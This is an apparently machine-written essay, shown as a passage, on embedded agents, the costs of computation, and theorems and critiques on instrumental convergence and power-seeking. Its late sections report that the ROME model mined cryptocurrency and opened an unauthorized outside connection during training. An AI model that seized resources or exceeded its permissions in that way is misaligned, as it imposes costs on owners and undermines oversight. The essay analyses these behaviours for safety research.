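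### When running a program has side effects

Kosoy is interested in the envelope partly because of traps, her term for irreversible mistakes. Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors and can never come back. In one possible world, only the left door leads to lasting reward, and in another, only the right door does. No learner can have low regret in both worlds, because it can't find out which one it is in until after it has chosen. An agent could still choose the action with the best expected result given its prior. But with traps, just approximating the best policy is NP-hard, even with only a few simple hypotheses. This means that no efficient method is known or likely to exist.

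The envelope can help with that calculation by letting the agent simulate the results of different actions, as often as it likes, without going through a real door. The agent might learn a rule for recognising safe actions from these simulations, and then explore the world taking only actions that the rule identifies as safe. It can't learn from simulations which of the two worlds it is in, but it can look for ways to find out that use few resources before it commits itself.

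An agent can learn by running programs on an attached computer only if its mistakes there are harmless. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes, as an approximation, that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. An agent that survives long enough can then learn most facts about computations. Kosoy recognises exceptions, such as a program that exploits a hardware flaw, and suggests that the agent could reduce the danger by varying the exact code it runs. She also warns that an agent certain its computations never have side effects might simulate a hostile agent that then escapes from the simulation.

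The standard theory of the value of computation, as used in *Learning to select computations*, assumes that computations have no external effects, so their only drawback is their cost. Many tools do have external effects. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, notes that a tool may act on the screen as well as return information, and that the agent may have to act just to obtain an observation.

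The agent should then count the harm a tool might do when deciding whether to use it. In the earlier example, the reliable tool had a net payoff of 79. If each call also had a one-in-a-thousand chance of deleting a file worth 20,000, the expected loss would be 20. That would reduce the net payoff to 59, and the agent would do better to answer immediately without the tool.

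## What changes when the environment itself runs the agent?

Even a program that deletes nothing affects the world, because the computer that runs it uses power and gives off heat. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which an agent can take one prize from a box of ten, or crack the box open and take them all. Each prize is worth one point. To crack the box, the agent has to reverse a hash, a function that is easy to compute but takes a great deal of computation to undo. The box also contains a thermometer and destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot, so an overheated agent earns nothing whichever option it chooses.

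A dualistic model can't represent the thermometer example, because the agent computes outside the environment and so can't warm anything in it. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) moves the agent into its environment in stages, starting with an agent whose resources are still separate from the environment.

### An agent that rewrites itself within fixed limits

This agent has t̃ steps of computation per cycle and l̃ bits of memory, which have to hold both its program and everything it remembers. (The tildes distinguish these limits from the time index t.) In each cycle, the program receives only the latest observation, and it outputs an action and the program for the next cycle. To remember something, the agent has to write it into that next program. If l̃ is 10,000 and the instructions take up 9,000 bits, 1,000 bits are left for memories, and an agent that shortens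 its instructions can remember more. If the program doesn't finish within t̃ steps, default values replace its output.

The best agent is the program with the highest expected utility among those that fit these limits. Orseau and Ring note that this definition is uncomputable, although a computer could run the program it picks out. The whole agent stays within the limits, unlike in Hutter's AIXItl, but the search for the best program takes place before the agent starts, and its resource use isn't counted.

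### Code and memory that the environment can change

Orseau and Ring make the agent space-embedded by putting its code and memory in the environment. In each cycle, the agent proposes a program for the next cycle, and the environment returns the one that will run. The two programs may differ because an engineer has installed an update or a fault has damaged the memory.

When the environment runs the agent, separate actions and observations are unnecessary. A robot can turn left by writing that command in its own memory, where the environment can read it and turn the wheels. The environment can likewise write a camera image directly into the robot's memory.

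A space-embedded agent can in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or more efficient code. Orseau and Ring point out that AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't make such predictions. The Gödel machine is Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. But an environment that can read an agent's code can also discriminate against that agent. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no agent can eventually do as well as every other agent in all environments.

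The space-embedded agent still has no limits on its computation, because a device with unlimited computing power runs its code outside the environment and returns the results immediately, however long the computation is.

### An agent that the environment computes

Orseau and Ring remove that device by having the environment compute the agent, which makes the agent space-time-embedded. Running the agent and the environment side by side on one computer would not be enough for this. The agent's computing has to be part of what happens in the environment, like the weather or the movement of a wheel. The agent's half of each cycle and the environment's half then become steps of the same process, so Orseau and Ring merge them:

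> π* = argmax V(π₁), taken over all π₁ of at most l̃ bits
>
> V(π_{<t}) = Σ ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) × [γ_t u(π_{1:t}) + V(π_{1:t})], summed over all possible π_t

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π₁ | The initial program, including any memory that it starts with |
| π_t | What the agent's part of the world contains at time t |
| π_{<t} and π_{1:t} | The history of those contents before time t, and up to and including time t |
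| ρ | The probability that the environment produces π_t, given the history before it |
| u | The utility of a history, between 0 and 1 |
| γ_t | The weight of step t, where all the weights add up to 1 |
| V | The expected weighted utility of all later steps |
| l̃ | The greatest length allowed for π₁, in bits |
| π* | The best initial program |

To see how the equation works, suppose that utility is 1 as long as the program still exists, and that only the four steps after installation count, each with weight 1/4. Program A takes no precautions and survives each step with probability 0.9. Program B uses the first step to copy itself to a safe place. It survives that step with probability only 0.8, but afterwards nothing can harm it. The value of A is (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) / 4, or about 0.77, and the value of B is 0.8, so B is better. If only the first two steps counted, A would be better,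 with 0.855 against 0.8.

The calculation doesn't include the number of operations that either program performs. Copying makes a difference only because it changes the chance of survival.

### What happens to the two limits

The time limit t̃ no longer appears in the definition, because the amount of computation the agent gets now depends on the environment. If a program needs a million operations and its computer is slow, the result arrives late. Whatever happens in the meantime is already part of ρ, so a separate penalty for the delay would count it twice. Bounded optimality assumes a fixed machine, but a space-time-embedded agent can affect the machine it runs on, and the value of its program includes the consequences of those changes.

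The length limit l̃ still applies, but only to the initial program. Without it, the best program might be infinitely long, since nothing is known about the environment at the start and a longer program could always handle more possibilities. Orseau and Ring interpret l̃ as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. Bill Hibbard notes in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that a finite environment would make the limit unnecessary. From the second step on, the agent's length depends on what the environment computes, so its memory can end up larger or smaller than l̃.

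Most of the costs that the first section listed separately are therefore included in ρ. Time spent computing, waiting for an outside source or checking its answer matters only if it changes what happens next. A third-party cost counts only if u gives it weight. The equation leaves out nothing that affects utility, but it doesn't separate the costs from one another. Someone who wants to know whether a better disk would help the agent more than a faster processor has to work that out from ρ.

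### A tape and a grid of cells

Orseau and Ring describe such a world in two ways. In one, it is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which belongs to the agent. The environment uses this tape as working memory, like the others, without an outside device or special interface. The agent is part of the machine's internal state. The machine can include more agents if each has its own tape.

The other picture is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a living cell with two or three living neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Some patterns keep their shape as they travel across the grid. The best known is the glider, which moves one cell diagonally every four steps.

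The agent starts as a square block of cells. If l̃ is 10,000 bits, the designers can set the cells in a 100 by 100 block, while the cells around it may be in any state. One small pattern inside the block is the agent's "heart", and utility is 1 as long as the heart is intact. Gliders arriving from outside can destroy it. The best initial program is the block whose heart is expected to survive for the most steps, and a large enough block may have to learn about its surroundings to keep its heart intact that long.

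In this world, the agent's time limit follows from the rules of the grid. Suppose the heart is at the centre of the block and the machinery defending it is next to it. A glider entering at a corner needs about 200 steps to travel the 50 cells to the centre. A cell affects only its neighbours in one step, so a warning from the corner takes at least 50 steps to reach the centre. That leaves the agent at most about 150 steps to work out and carry out a response.

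The agent may also drift away from its original cells or mix with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring say π_t is then best seen as a window onto whichever part of the world the utility function evaluates. If the aim is to have as many living cells as possible, for instance, the window could cover the entire grid, even though π₁ is still limited to l̃ bits. Where the agent ends is then a matter of definition, which their framework leaves open.

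### Predicting a world that the prediction changes

An embedded agent changes its environment when it calculates the consequences of its actions. A fully accurate prediction would have to include the effects of making the prediction, so the calculation refers to itself.

Orseau and Ring do not require the agent to solve this problem. Their definition evaluates each initial program by what would happen if the environment ran it, including side effects, and selects the program with the highest value. That program may reason about its own computing, or it may do well without doing so.

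In the game with the thermometer, a program that takes one prize without much thought has a value of 1. A program that starts reversing the hash overheats and gets 0, and so does one that spends so long deciding whether to try that it overheats before it acts. The definition ranks all three correctly, even if none of them models its own temperature.

A fourth program already contains the answer to the hash. It cracks the box at once, stays cool and earns 10 points. If ρ describes one particular box exactly and the answer fits in l̃ bits, this is the best program, because the definition compares every program that fits. Someone has to find the answer before writing the program, but the definition doesn't count that work. If ρ instead gives equal probability to a great many boxes with different hashes, the stored answer is almost always useless and the best choice is to take one prize.

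Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, agree that this framework fits the real world better than the traditional one, but show that the difficulty returns for an agent that must reason about its own successors. They study an agent that treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment and justifies its choices in formal logic. Simple ways of building it lead to either the procrastination paradox or the Löbian obstacle. Orseau and Ring's definition ranks such agents by their outcomes but doesn't include a method for building one that avoids both problems.

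### A definition that needs a model of the world

The equation defines the best initial program but gives no method for finding it. Evaluating even one program would require knowing ρ, and Orseau and Ring write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ (i.e., the universe in which we live)". Hibbard notes that the framework has no formula for computing ρ from observations, since it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes.

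Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal distribution, which covers all computable environments, adjusted to include everything people know about the real environment. Soares objects that this leaves out the hard part, which is explaining how an agent can learn about a universe that contains and computes it. A framework whose users must supply their beliefs as ρ assumes that much of this learning has already happened. His criticism applies to the framework as a theory of learning, but not as a statement of what designers are trying to achieve given what they already believe.

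Restricting an agent to a manageable set of possible worlds can also exclude the world it is in. Soares imagines an agent that considers only environments that take at most t steps per cycle. If it simulates 1,000 of them, it may take 1,000 × t steps per cycle itself. The world that computes the agent must take at least as many, so the agent doesn't consider that world and, in Soares's words, "would assign zero probability to its own existence". Raising t doesn't help, because the agent's own computing grows with it. The same problem applies to AIXItl, whatever its limits are.

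Keeping the full universal distribution also has problems. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study versions of AIXI that predict their own actions by the same rules as their observations, which is the most direct way to embed AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the resulting agent, Joint AIXI, as an example of these problems because it fails to learn some sequences chosen by an adversary.

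Orseau and Ring also concede that their framework might be a step backward from bounded optimality for narrow AI. An engineer who wants a better chess program benefits from a list of moves and a clock, which their equation doesn't include.

### Worlds that follow one rule everywhere

We can conclude more about embedded agents if we assume something about the environment. *The World Is Bigger!*, by Lewandowski and colleagues, assumes that the environment is computationally universal, so it can run any algorithm, and uniformly local, so each small part changes by the same rule and depends only on the parts nearby. The paper calls this a universal-local environment. Formally, its state consists of infinitely many cells, only finitely many of which are not blank, and a computer can work out the next state in polynomial time.

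The Game of Life is universal, because other researchers have built a universal Turing machine in it, and local, because each cell's next state depends only on the cell itself and its eight neighbours. Lewandowski and colleagues use it to show that universal-local environments exist and don't propose programming an agent there.

Locality determines how much of the world an observer must know to make a prediction. Predicting a cell's state one step ahead requires knowing the 3-by-3 block around it, and predicting it k steps ahead can require knowing a block with sides of 2k + 1. For 100 steps, that block contains 40,401 cells. An agent of fixed size that tries to predict further ahead eventually needs more information than it can hold.

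The agent in this world is an embedded automaton, which consists of:

- input cells, which correspond to observations
- output cells, which correspond to actions
- internal cells, which might hold the weights of a neural network
- a rule that computes the next internal state from the input and the current internal state, as a learning algorithm does
- a rule that computes the output from the same two things, as a policy does.

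The environment's ordinary dynamics carry out both rules. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the internal cells depend on nothing outside except the input cells, the automaton is in the same position as a traditional agent that sees only part of its environment's state. This recovers the dualistic picture as a special case, but the condition is a strong one. Under it, a glider that wrecks the internal cells has to come in through the input cells, and the formalism treats the damage as one more update of the internal state.

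### Why the automaton's capacity is bounded

The automaton has a finite number of internal cells, so it can take only finitely many states, and Lewandowski and colleagues use the number of states to bound its capacity. Twenty cells with two colours each have 2²⁰ possible states, about a million. If the input never changes, the automaton must return to an earlier state within about a million steps, and from then on it repeats itself with a period no longer than that. Adding cells raises this limit, but the environment has no such limit, so some patterns of behaviour will always be beyond the automaton's reach.

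Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further constraints. An automaton in such a world has a minimum size, so it can't read or write arbitrarily small parts of its environment. And the environment may need several steps to carry out one step of the automaton, so the automaton can't keep up with everything that happens around it. The second constraint serves as the time limit missing from Orseau and Ring's work, but Lewandowski and colleagues don't estimate its size.

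### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues want an objective that makes an agent use its limited capacity to keep learning. They propose interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past behaviour makes that future predictable. It relies on algorithmic complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. For behaviour over the next T steps, interactivity is

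> I_T = K(future) − K(future | past)

where the second term is the length of the shortest program that produces the future when it has the past as input. Behaviour here means the automaton's inputs together with its outputs. Three cases with approximate values show what the measure rewards.

| Next 1,000 bits of behaviour | K(future) | K(future given past) | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | A few bits | A few bits | About 0 |
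| New coin tosses | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | About 0 |
| Earlier coin tosses, repeated | 1,000 bits | A few bits | Nearly 1,000 bits |

Their first theorem puts the highest interactivity an automaton can reach between αC and C, give or take a constant, where C is the automaton's capacity and α is some fraction below 1. To prove the lower bound, they describe an automaton that stores part of its history and uses the rest of its capacity to simulate a smaller automaton. The larger automaton searches all the smaller one's possible futures and picks the best. This search would take an enormous number of steps, which the theorem doesn't account for.

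Lewandowski and colleagues also claim that interactivity measures how well an agent can keep adapting. They call this a thesis because it is speculative and philosophical. The last row of the table is a reason to doubt it, since an automaton that keeps replaying a stored list of coin tosses scores well without adapting to anything. Their proof that an agent does worse if it stops learning doesn't exclude this case. They treat an automaton as having stopped learning only when its internal state stops changing, so one that keeps track of its place in the list still counts as learning.

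### Experiments with linear and nonlinear networks

No program can compute K in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that estimates its future behaviour. Interactivity then becomes the amount by which learning reduces the predictor's errors:

> Î_T ≈ Σ (δ²_static − δ²_dynamic), summed over the next steps

Here δ_static is the error of a frozen copy of the predictor and δ_dynamic is the error of a copy that keeps learning. Interactivity is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's, so totals of 50 and 20 give an interactivity of 30. Interactivity is about zero if the behaviour is constant, because both totals soon fall to zero, and also if it is pure noise, because learning doesn't help.

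In the experiments, the agent had no external environment and observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor was linear, and the policy was a neural network with up to four layers. At each time step, the procedure was as follows:

1. The policy generates a sequence of ten actions.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor and a learning copy both try to predict the sequence, and the program adds up their squared errors.
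3. The policy's weights change slightly in the direction that increases the difference between the two sums.
4. The agent takes one real action with the new policy, and the actual predictor learns from it.

The policy therefore has to keep finding behaviour that the predictor can't predict yet but could learn to predict within ten steps.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared deep linear networks with networks that use ReLU, a nonlinear operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear networks sustained their interactivity, and their actions formed a slowly changing wave that a fixed linear predictor can follow only briefly. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions showed no predictable structure. Among the linear networks, widening the layers raised interactivity slightly, while adding layers raised it a lot and made it oscillate more. The paper shows these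 scores as curves with shaded error bars and no significance test, so the comparison is qualitative.

The benefit of depth has little to do with what a network can represent, because several linear layers compute the same kind of function as one (the product of four matrices is again a matrix). The agent also rescales its output at the end, but it does this at every depth. Lewandowski and colleagues explain the benefit by saying that a larger network can change its linear function more quickly, which would mean that depth helped because of how these networks learn.

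The ReLU networks may have failed partly because of how they were trained. To adjust the policy, the program has to trace each weight's effect through ten successive uses of a four-layer network, or 40 layers in all. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that such calculations can become unstable and that this may account for some of the difference. They also estimate that the computation grows with the horizon times the square of the depth, so doubling both takes eight times as much computation.

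An agent in this setup also has to keep learning, because if the predictor stops changing, the frozen and learning copies are identical and interactivity is zero by definition. Lewandowski and colleagues speculate that an agent that can sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any goal-directed behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, but their experiments include no other goals. An agent in Orseau and Ring's grid that has found a reliable way to protect its heart has no reason to keep changing.

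### Does memory outside the automaton count?

The crossing-out machine from the second section checks a row of brackets by marking them. In Lewandowski and colleagues' formalism, that row belongs to the environment, so the machine's own capacity is tiny, yet it can check rows of any length. Their proof treats the automaton as a finite-state machine that could never check brackets in general. That is correct if the automaton can't change what it will read later, but not if its outputs come back to it as inputs. The bound on internal states still holds, but it doesn't limit what the automaton can do with the help of its marks.

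The definition of interactivity counts state outside the automaton, which causes a problem for the theorem's upper bound. Suppose a loop of a million randomly coloured cells circulates past the input cell of an automaton that does nothing. The automaton's inputs count as part of its behaviour, and after one full turn of the loop, the past completely predicts the next turn. Its interactivity is therefore about a million bits, even if its capacity is a single bit. The proof of the upper bound assumes that the automaton generates its own behaviour, so the behaviour can't be more complex than the automaton. With inputs from a rich environment, the bound could hold only if its constant could grow with the contents of that environment.

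The assumption is more reasonable for the agent in the experiments, which sees only its own actions. But it also uses outside memory. Apart from its weights, its only record of what it has been doing is its last action, 1,000 numbers that it writes to its boundary and reads back at the next step. Those numbers aren't part of its internal state under the formal definition.

Universal-local environments would be well suited to measuring how long it takes to use such memory, although Lewandowski and colleagues don't use them for this. On a grid like that of the Game of Life, a signal travels at most one cell per step, so reading a mark 50 cells away and getting the answer back takes at least 100 steps. An automaton that can wait 100 steps for a stored item can therefore use at most the 10,201 cells in the 101-by-101 block around it. If it can wait 1,000 steps, the limit is about a million cells.

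## What happens when an agent can enlarge its own budget?

The time an automaton can wait limits how much outside memory it can use. A company with the same limit could buy faster computers. Once an agent's actions can raise its budget, it has to decide how much of that budget to spend on increasing it.

Let V(x) be the value of having x units of computation for a task. With a fixed budget B, the agent can do no better than V(B). If it can also spend c units to gain g more, it has to compare

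> V(B) with V(B − c + g)

Suppose V(x) is 10 times the square root of x, and the agent has 100 units and can gain 300 by spending 20. In the last column of the table, the only change is that units beyond the first 100 are worth nothing.

| What the agent does | Units left for the task | Value | Value if it stops rising at 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys nothing | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Buys, and the purchase works | 380 | 195 | 100 |
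| Buys, and the purchase fails | 80 | 89 | 89 |

In the first case, the purchase is worth trying if it has more than about a 10% chance of working. In the second, it breaks even at best, and any risk of failure makes it a loss.

Diminishing returns alone don't stop the agent from buying. A second purchase on the same terms would add 62 to the value and a third would add 50. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so the agent stops only if the price rises or it has a better use for its time.

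In 2008, Steve Omohundro argued informally that a highly capable AI system with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, because they would help it achieve that goal, and to preserve itself and its goal. Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence. Marvin Minsky had earlier speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, might use up the Earth to build computers for the search.

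### A model of regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into theorems. They divide the world into regions, and at each time step the agent chooses an action in every region. It also has a set of resources R, which it divides among the regions. The resources R_i that it allocates to region i determine which actions it can take there. Two functions give the results of an action a_i in a region whose state is s_i:

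- T_i(a_i, s_i) is the region's next state.
- T^R_i(R_i, a_i, s_i) is the set of resources that the agent has from that region afterwards.

Resources that the agent doesn't allocate carry over to the next step. Resources can be energy, matter, machines or techniques. For instance, a rocket could be a resource that the agent needs for any action to have an effect in a distant region. The agent's utility is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of all the regions, and the agent follows the feasible strategy with the highest utility.

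The theorems concern a region to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that it values every state in it equally. A null action there brings in no new resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan for the region in which every action returns all the resources it used and at least one action brings in new ones. A cheap lunch that needs no initial resources is a "free lunch".

Let u be the highest utility the agent can get from the other regions without any resources from region i. Suppose that a cheap lunch in region i would supply what the agent needs for a plan elsewhere with utility above u, and that the cheap lunch uses only resources which that plan leaves idle. Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i at least once. To prove this, note that the agent is indifferent to what happens in region i, so the region adds the same constant to the utility of every strategy. A strategy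 that takes nothing from region i gets at most u plus that constant, while the plan that uses the cheap lunch gets more.

A weaker theorem doesn't require the new resources to be useful. Under this theorem, if some optimal strategy leaves enough resources idle for a cheap lunch in the region, at least one optimal strategy takes new resources there. Nothing in the model discourages the agent from taking resources it has no use for.

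Another version of the theorem covers an agent that cares a little about the region. If Δu_i is the largest difference in value between any two states of the region, the agent still takes resources there when the better plan's utility is above u + Δu_i. For example, if the agent can get utility 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 195 with them, the theorem applies when Δu_i is below 95 and makes no prediction when it is above 95.

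### The Bit Universe

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world in which each region is a row of m cells. Each cell contains 0, 1 or X (disorder). At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or 1 into X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit to change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

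Suppose a region g has six 0s and a weight of 1, and a region h has four bits and a weight of 0. Without touching h, the agent can burn three of the 0s in g and use the energy to turn the other three into 1s, for a utility of 3. If it burns all four bits in h, it can turn four of the 0s in g into 1s, then burn one of the remaining two to change the other, for a utility of 5. In general, if the other regions contain at least m 0s, every optimal strategy burns all the bits in h or all but one.

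Giving h a high weight doesn't protect it either. Suppose people live in h and want it to stay 0101. An agent that gives h a low weight burns its bits, and one that gives it a high weight turns it into 1111. Only an agent that valued the pattern 0101 itself would leave the region as they want it.

### What the theorem assumes about the price

In this model, an agent gives up nothing to take resources except the temporary use of idle ones. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since panels take energy to make and return it later. But their definition requires every single action to return what it used, so an investment that returns its resources several steps later doesn't qualify. Neither does the purchase in the table above, which uses up 20 units. Such a purchase may still be worthwhile, but showing that requires comparing what the agent uses with what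 it gains, which the theorem's assumptions make unnecessary.

The model doesn't account for time or attention either. The agent acts in all regions at once, and only the final state counts, so a detour through region i doesn't delay anything that matters to the agent. Burning a bit in the Bit Universe is a free lunch by construction, because it requires no energy.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider the claim that powerful machines would leave humanity alone because there are so many resources elsewhere. They answer that a machine could take those and Earth's too, so one would have to show that what Earth has isn't worth the resources needed to take it. They find this implausible because a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. Those figures measure the available energy but leave out the resources needed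 to collect it and overcome whoever objects, which is what the disagreement is about.

They also acknowledge that their agent has unlimited computation and is separate from its environment. They can represent extra computing power only crudely, for example by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it obtains a certain resource. The budget that the agent can enlarge in their model therefore consists of materials for acting, not computation. They suggest building a better model starting from Orseau and Ring's framework, where the length limit applies only to the agent's initial program, so its memory can grow.

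### Worth having and worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. An agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the delivery by stopping to gather resources. A far more capable agent might be able to acquire resources at lower cost, but Gallow replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so assuming that its costs are low already assumes something about its desires.

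He then asks what follows if we know nothing about those desires. He draws them at random, giving each possible world an independent value with the same average. The description of a world includes what the agent did to bring it about. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, such as continuing to calculate digits of π or stopping to take apart human cities.

With three or more acts, some biases appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. If the random values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. This square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 1/2 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to rank first, and also more likely to rank last. If an agent has two acts with certain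 outcomes and one with four equally likely outcomes, it chooses each certain act with a probability of about 36% and the uncertain one with about 28%. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such. An agent that improves its own thinking may even leave more to chance, since it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

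Gallow's result depends on how he samples the agent's desires. An agent that wants as many digits of π as possible values all worlds with the same number of digits equally, and more computers help it reach better ones. Under random desires, a world with more digits is no more likely to be better, so a computer has no general use. Gallow is answering an argument that assumes we don't know what the agent wants. He calls it a fair concern that training an agent for a task might make it more likely to want that task, but he sets the point aside. The Benson-Tilsen and Soares theorems start from a given utility function. Both results can therefore be correct, and predicting what a particular agent will do requires knowing what it wants and what it would have to give up to get resources.

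*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is "something importantly right" in the idea of convergence and offers several definitions of power that many goals favour to different degrees. But it also proves that no such definition ranks every pair of options. If one plan brings in more money and another more computers, for example, neither may count as giving more power, and the general tendency to seek power then doesn't help predict which plan the agent will choose.

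In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's version also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. The theorems on regions don't need one, because they compare the utilities of complete strategies.

### Counting the options

Alexander Turner and colleagues prove another set of theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They measure a state's power by how much reward the best policy could earn from there, averaged over the rewards the agent might care about. The theorems show that states with more options tend to have more power.

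Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two places, and the three final states have rewards of 3, 1 and 0 in some order. Entering the room is better in four of the six possible orders, because shutdown gets the 3 in only two. Turner and colleagues prove that, in general, at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that agents with long horizons would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

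Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, shows that this kind of prediction depends heavily on how the states are described. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In the example above, just three such states would put the highest of the five rewards in Dreamland in three fifths of the rearrangements, so by the same count we would predict that most agents choose to stay there. If that is true, adding a Dreamland is an easy remedy for the danger. If a capable agent would instead see that all the Dreamland states are much the same, we can learn little about shutdown from counting states either.

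The theorems on regions don't rely on counting, so Dreamland doesn't undermine them. But Thorstad also points out that an argument for catastrophe has to show how much power an agent would seek. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's general theorems guarantee only one action that yields resources. The agent does take nearly everything in the Bit Universe, but there it can burn any bit freely and always has a use for the extra energy.

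Thorstad also objects that rearranging rewards says little about which values an agent is likely to have. He could have robbed an old lady instead of helping her across the street, he argues, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have valued robbery. The best reply is that training sometimes goes wrong. Thorstad mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He accepts such cases but thinks that broader training makes them rarer and milder. As evidence, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. But what a model says when someone describes the wrong choice to it may differ from what it does while working on a task.

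Thorstad's remaining objection is that power in Turner's sense is just the ability to achieve one's goals, which could include benefiting humanity or saving the whales. This is right, but an agent with a harmless goal can still use up something others need.

### Who pays for the extra budget

An agent that can raise its own budget may take resources that others are already using. This can harm them much more than the delays that programs cause one another when they share memory.

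Suppose the 300 units in the opening example belong to an owner who, like the agent, gets value from computation equal to 10 times the square root of the number of units. The agent spends 20 of its own units to take them.

| | Agent | Owner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 173 | 273 |
| After the agent takes 300 units | 195 | 0 | 195 |

If we count only the agent's own budget and leave out the owner's hardware, the agent gains 95 by using 20 units. If we count both parties, there is a loss of 78. If the owner's machines would otherwise have stood idle, the owner would lose little beyond electricity and wear, and the total would be higher. The owner's loss therefore depends on what they would have done with the hardware, which the agent may have no way of knowing.

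If the owner sold the agent 100 units, the agent would gain 41 and the owner would lose 32 before payment, so any payment between those amounts would leave both better off. But after paying, the agent would gain less than 10, compared with 95 from taking all 300 units. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that agents in their model trade only as long as trading brings them more than taking resources by force or other means.

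This changes if other people treat an agent differently depending on what kind of agent it is. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists such situations as exceptions to convergence and notes that an agent might want to change its goals so that it always honours contracts. If owners refuse to deal with an agent that takes things, taking 300 units once could lose it more than ten profitable trades. The exception applies only if owners can detect the taking and the agent still needs them afterwards.

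The other remedy is to charge the agent for the resources it takes. At 0.58 per unit, the owner's average loss, the 300 units would cost the agent 173, and it would not take them. At 0.30 per unit, they would cost 90, and it would still take them. A penalty in the agent's utility function works the same way. It has to exceed what the resources are worth to the agent, so a penalty that is large enough today may be too small once the agent finds a better use for them.

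### Mining on training hardware

*Let It Flow* (2025), the developers' technical report on ROME, describes a real case of unauthorized resource use. ROME is a language model that a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba trained to use tools for programming and other tasks. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model ran code in an environment that was supposed to be closed off.

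The team first learned of the problem when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money. The developers suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring across several training runs. They compared the alert times with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They then found in the model's logs that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

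According to *Let It Flow*, the agent used the project's graphics processors for mining and once opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer. Nobody had prompted it to do either, and its tasks didn't require it to. The developers say the mining diverted computation from training, raised operating costs and exposed them to legal and reputational risk. These consequences all fell on people, not the agent. If the reward depended only on completing the task, as is common in such training, the agent had no reason to avoid them.

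The report leaves out how much computing time the mining used, how many episodes involved it and whether it earned any money. The evidence comes from the developers' own logs. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its questions. The developers tightened the restrictions on the model and created training examples in which an agent faces similar temptations and acts safely.

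Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case with the long-standing warning about convergent goals. The developers also call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use, but they don't identify a goal it served. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent takes resources to use them elsewhere. ROME already had the processors, and nothing in the report indicates that it could have spent the proceeds on its tasks. It may have reproduced a pattern from its training data or stumbled on the behaviour while exploring. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents seek resources to serve their goals, but it clearly shows that an agent's activity can impose costs on others that its task doesn't account for.

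## Where should the line around the agent be drawn when costs are counted?

ROME's mining was free only if one counted costs to the model and not its developers' bills. Physicists have dealt with a stranger case, in which leaving out one item seems to break a law of nature.

### An engine that seems to run on information

In 1929, the physicist Leo Szilard described an engine that consists of a box with a single gas particle inside. The surroundings stay at a temperature T, and the particle keeps exchanging heat with the walls. An operator runs the engine in cycles:

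1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the particle in one half.
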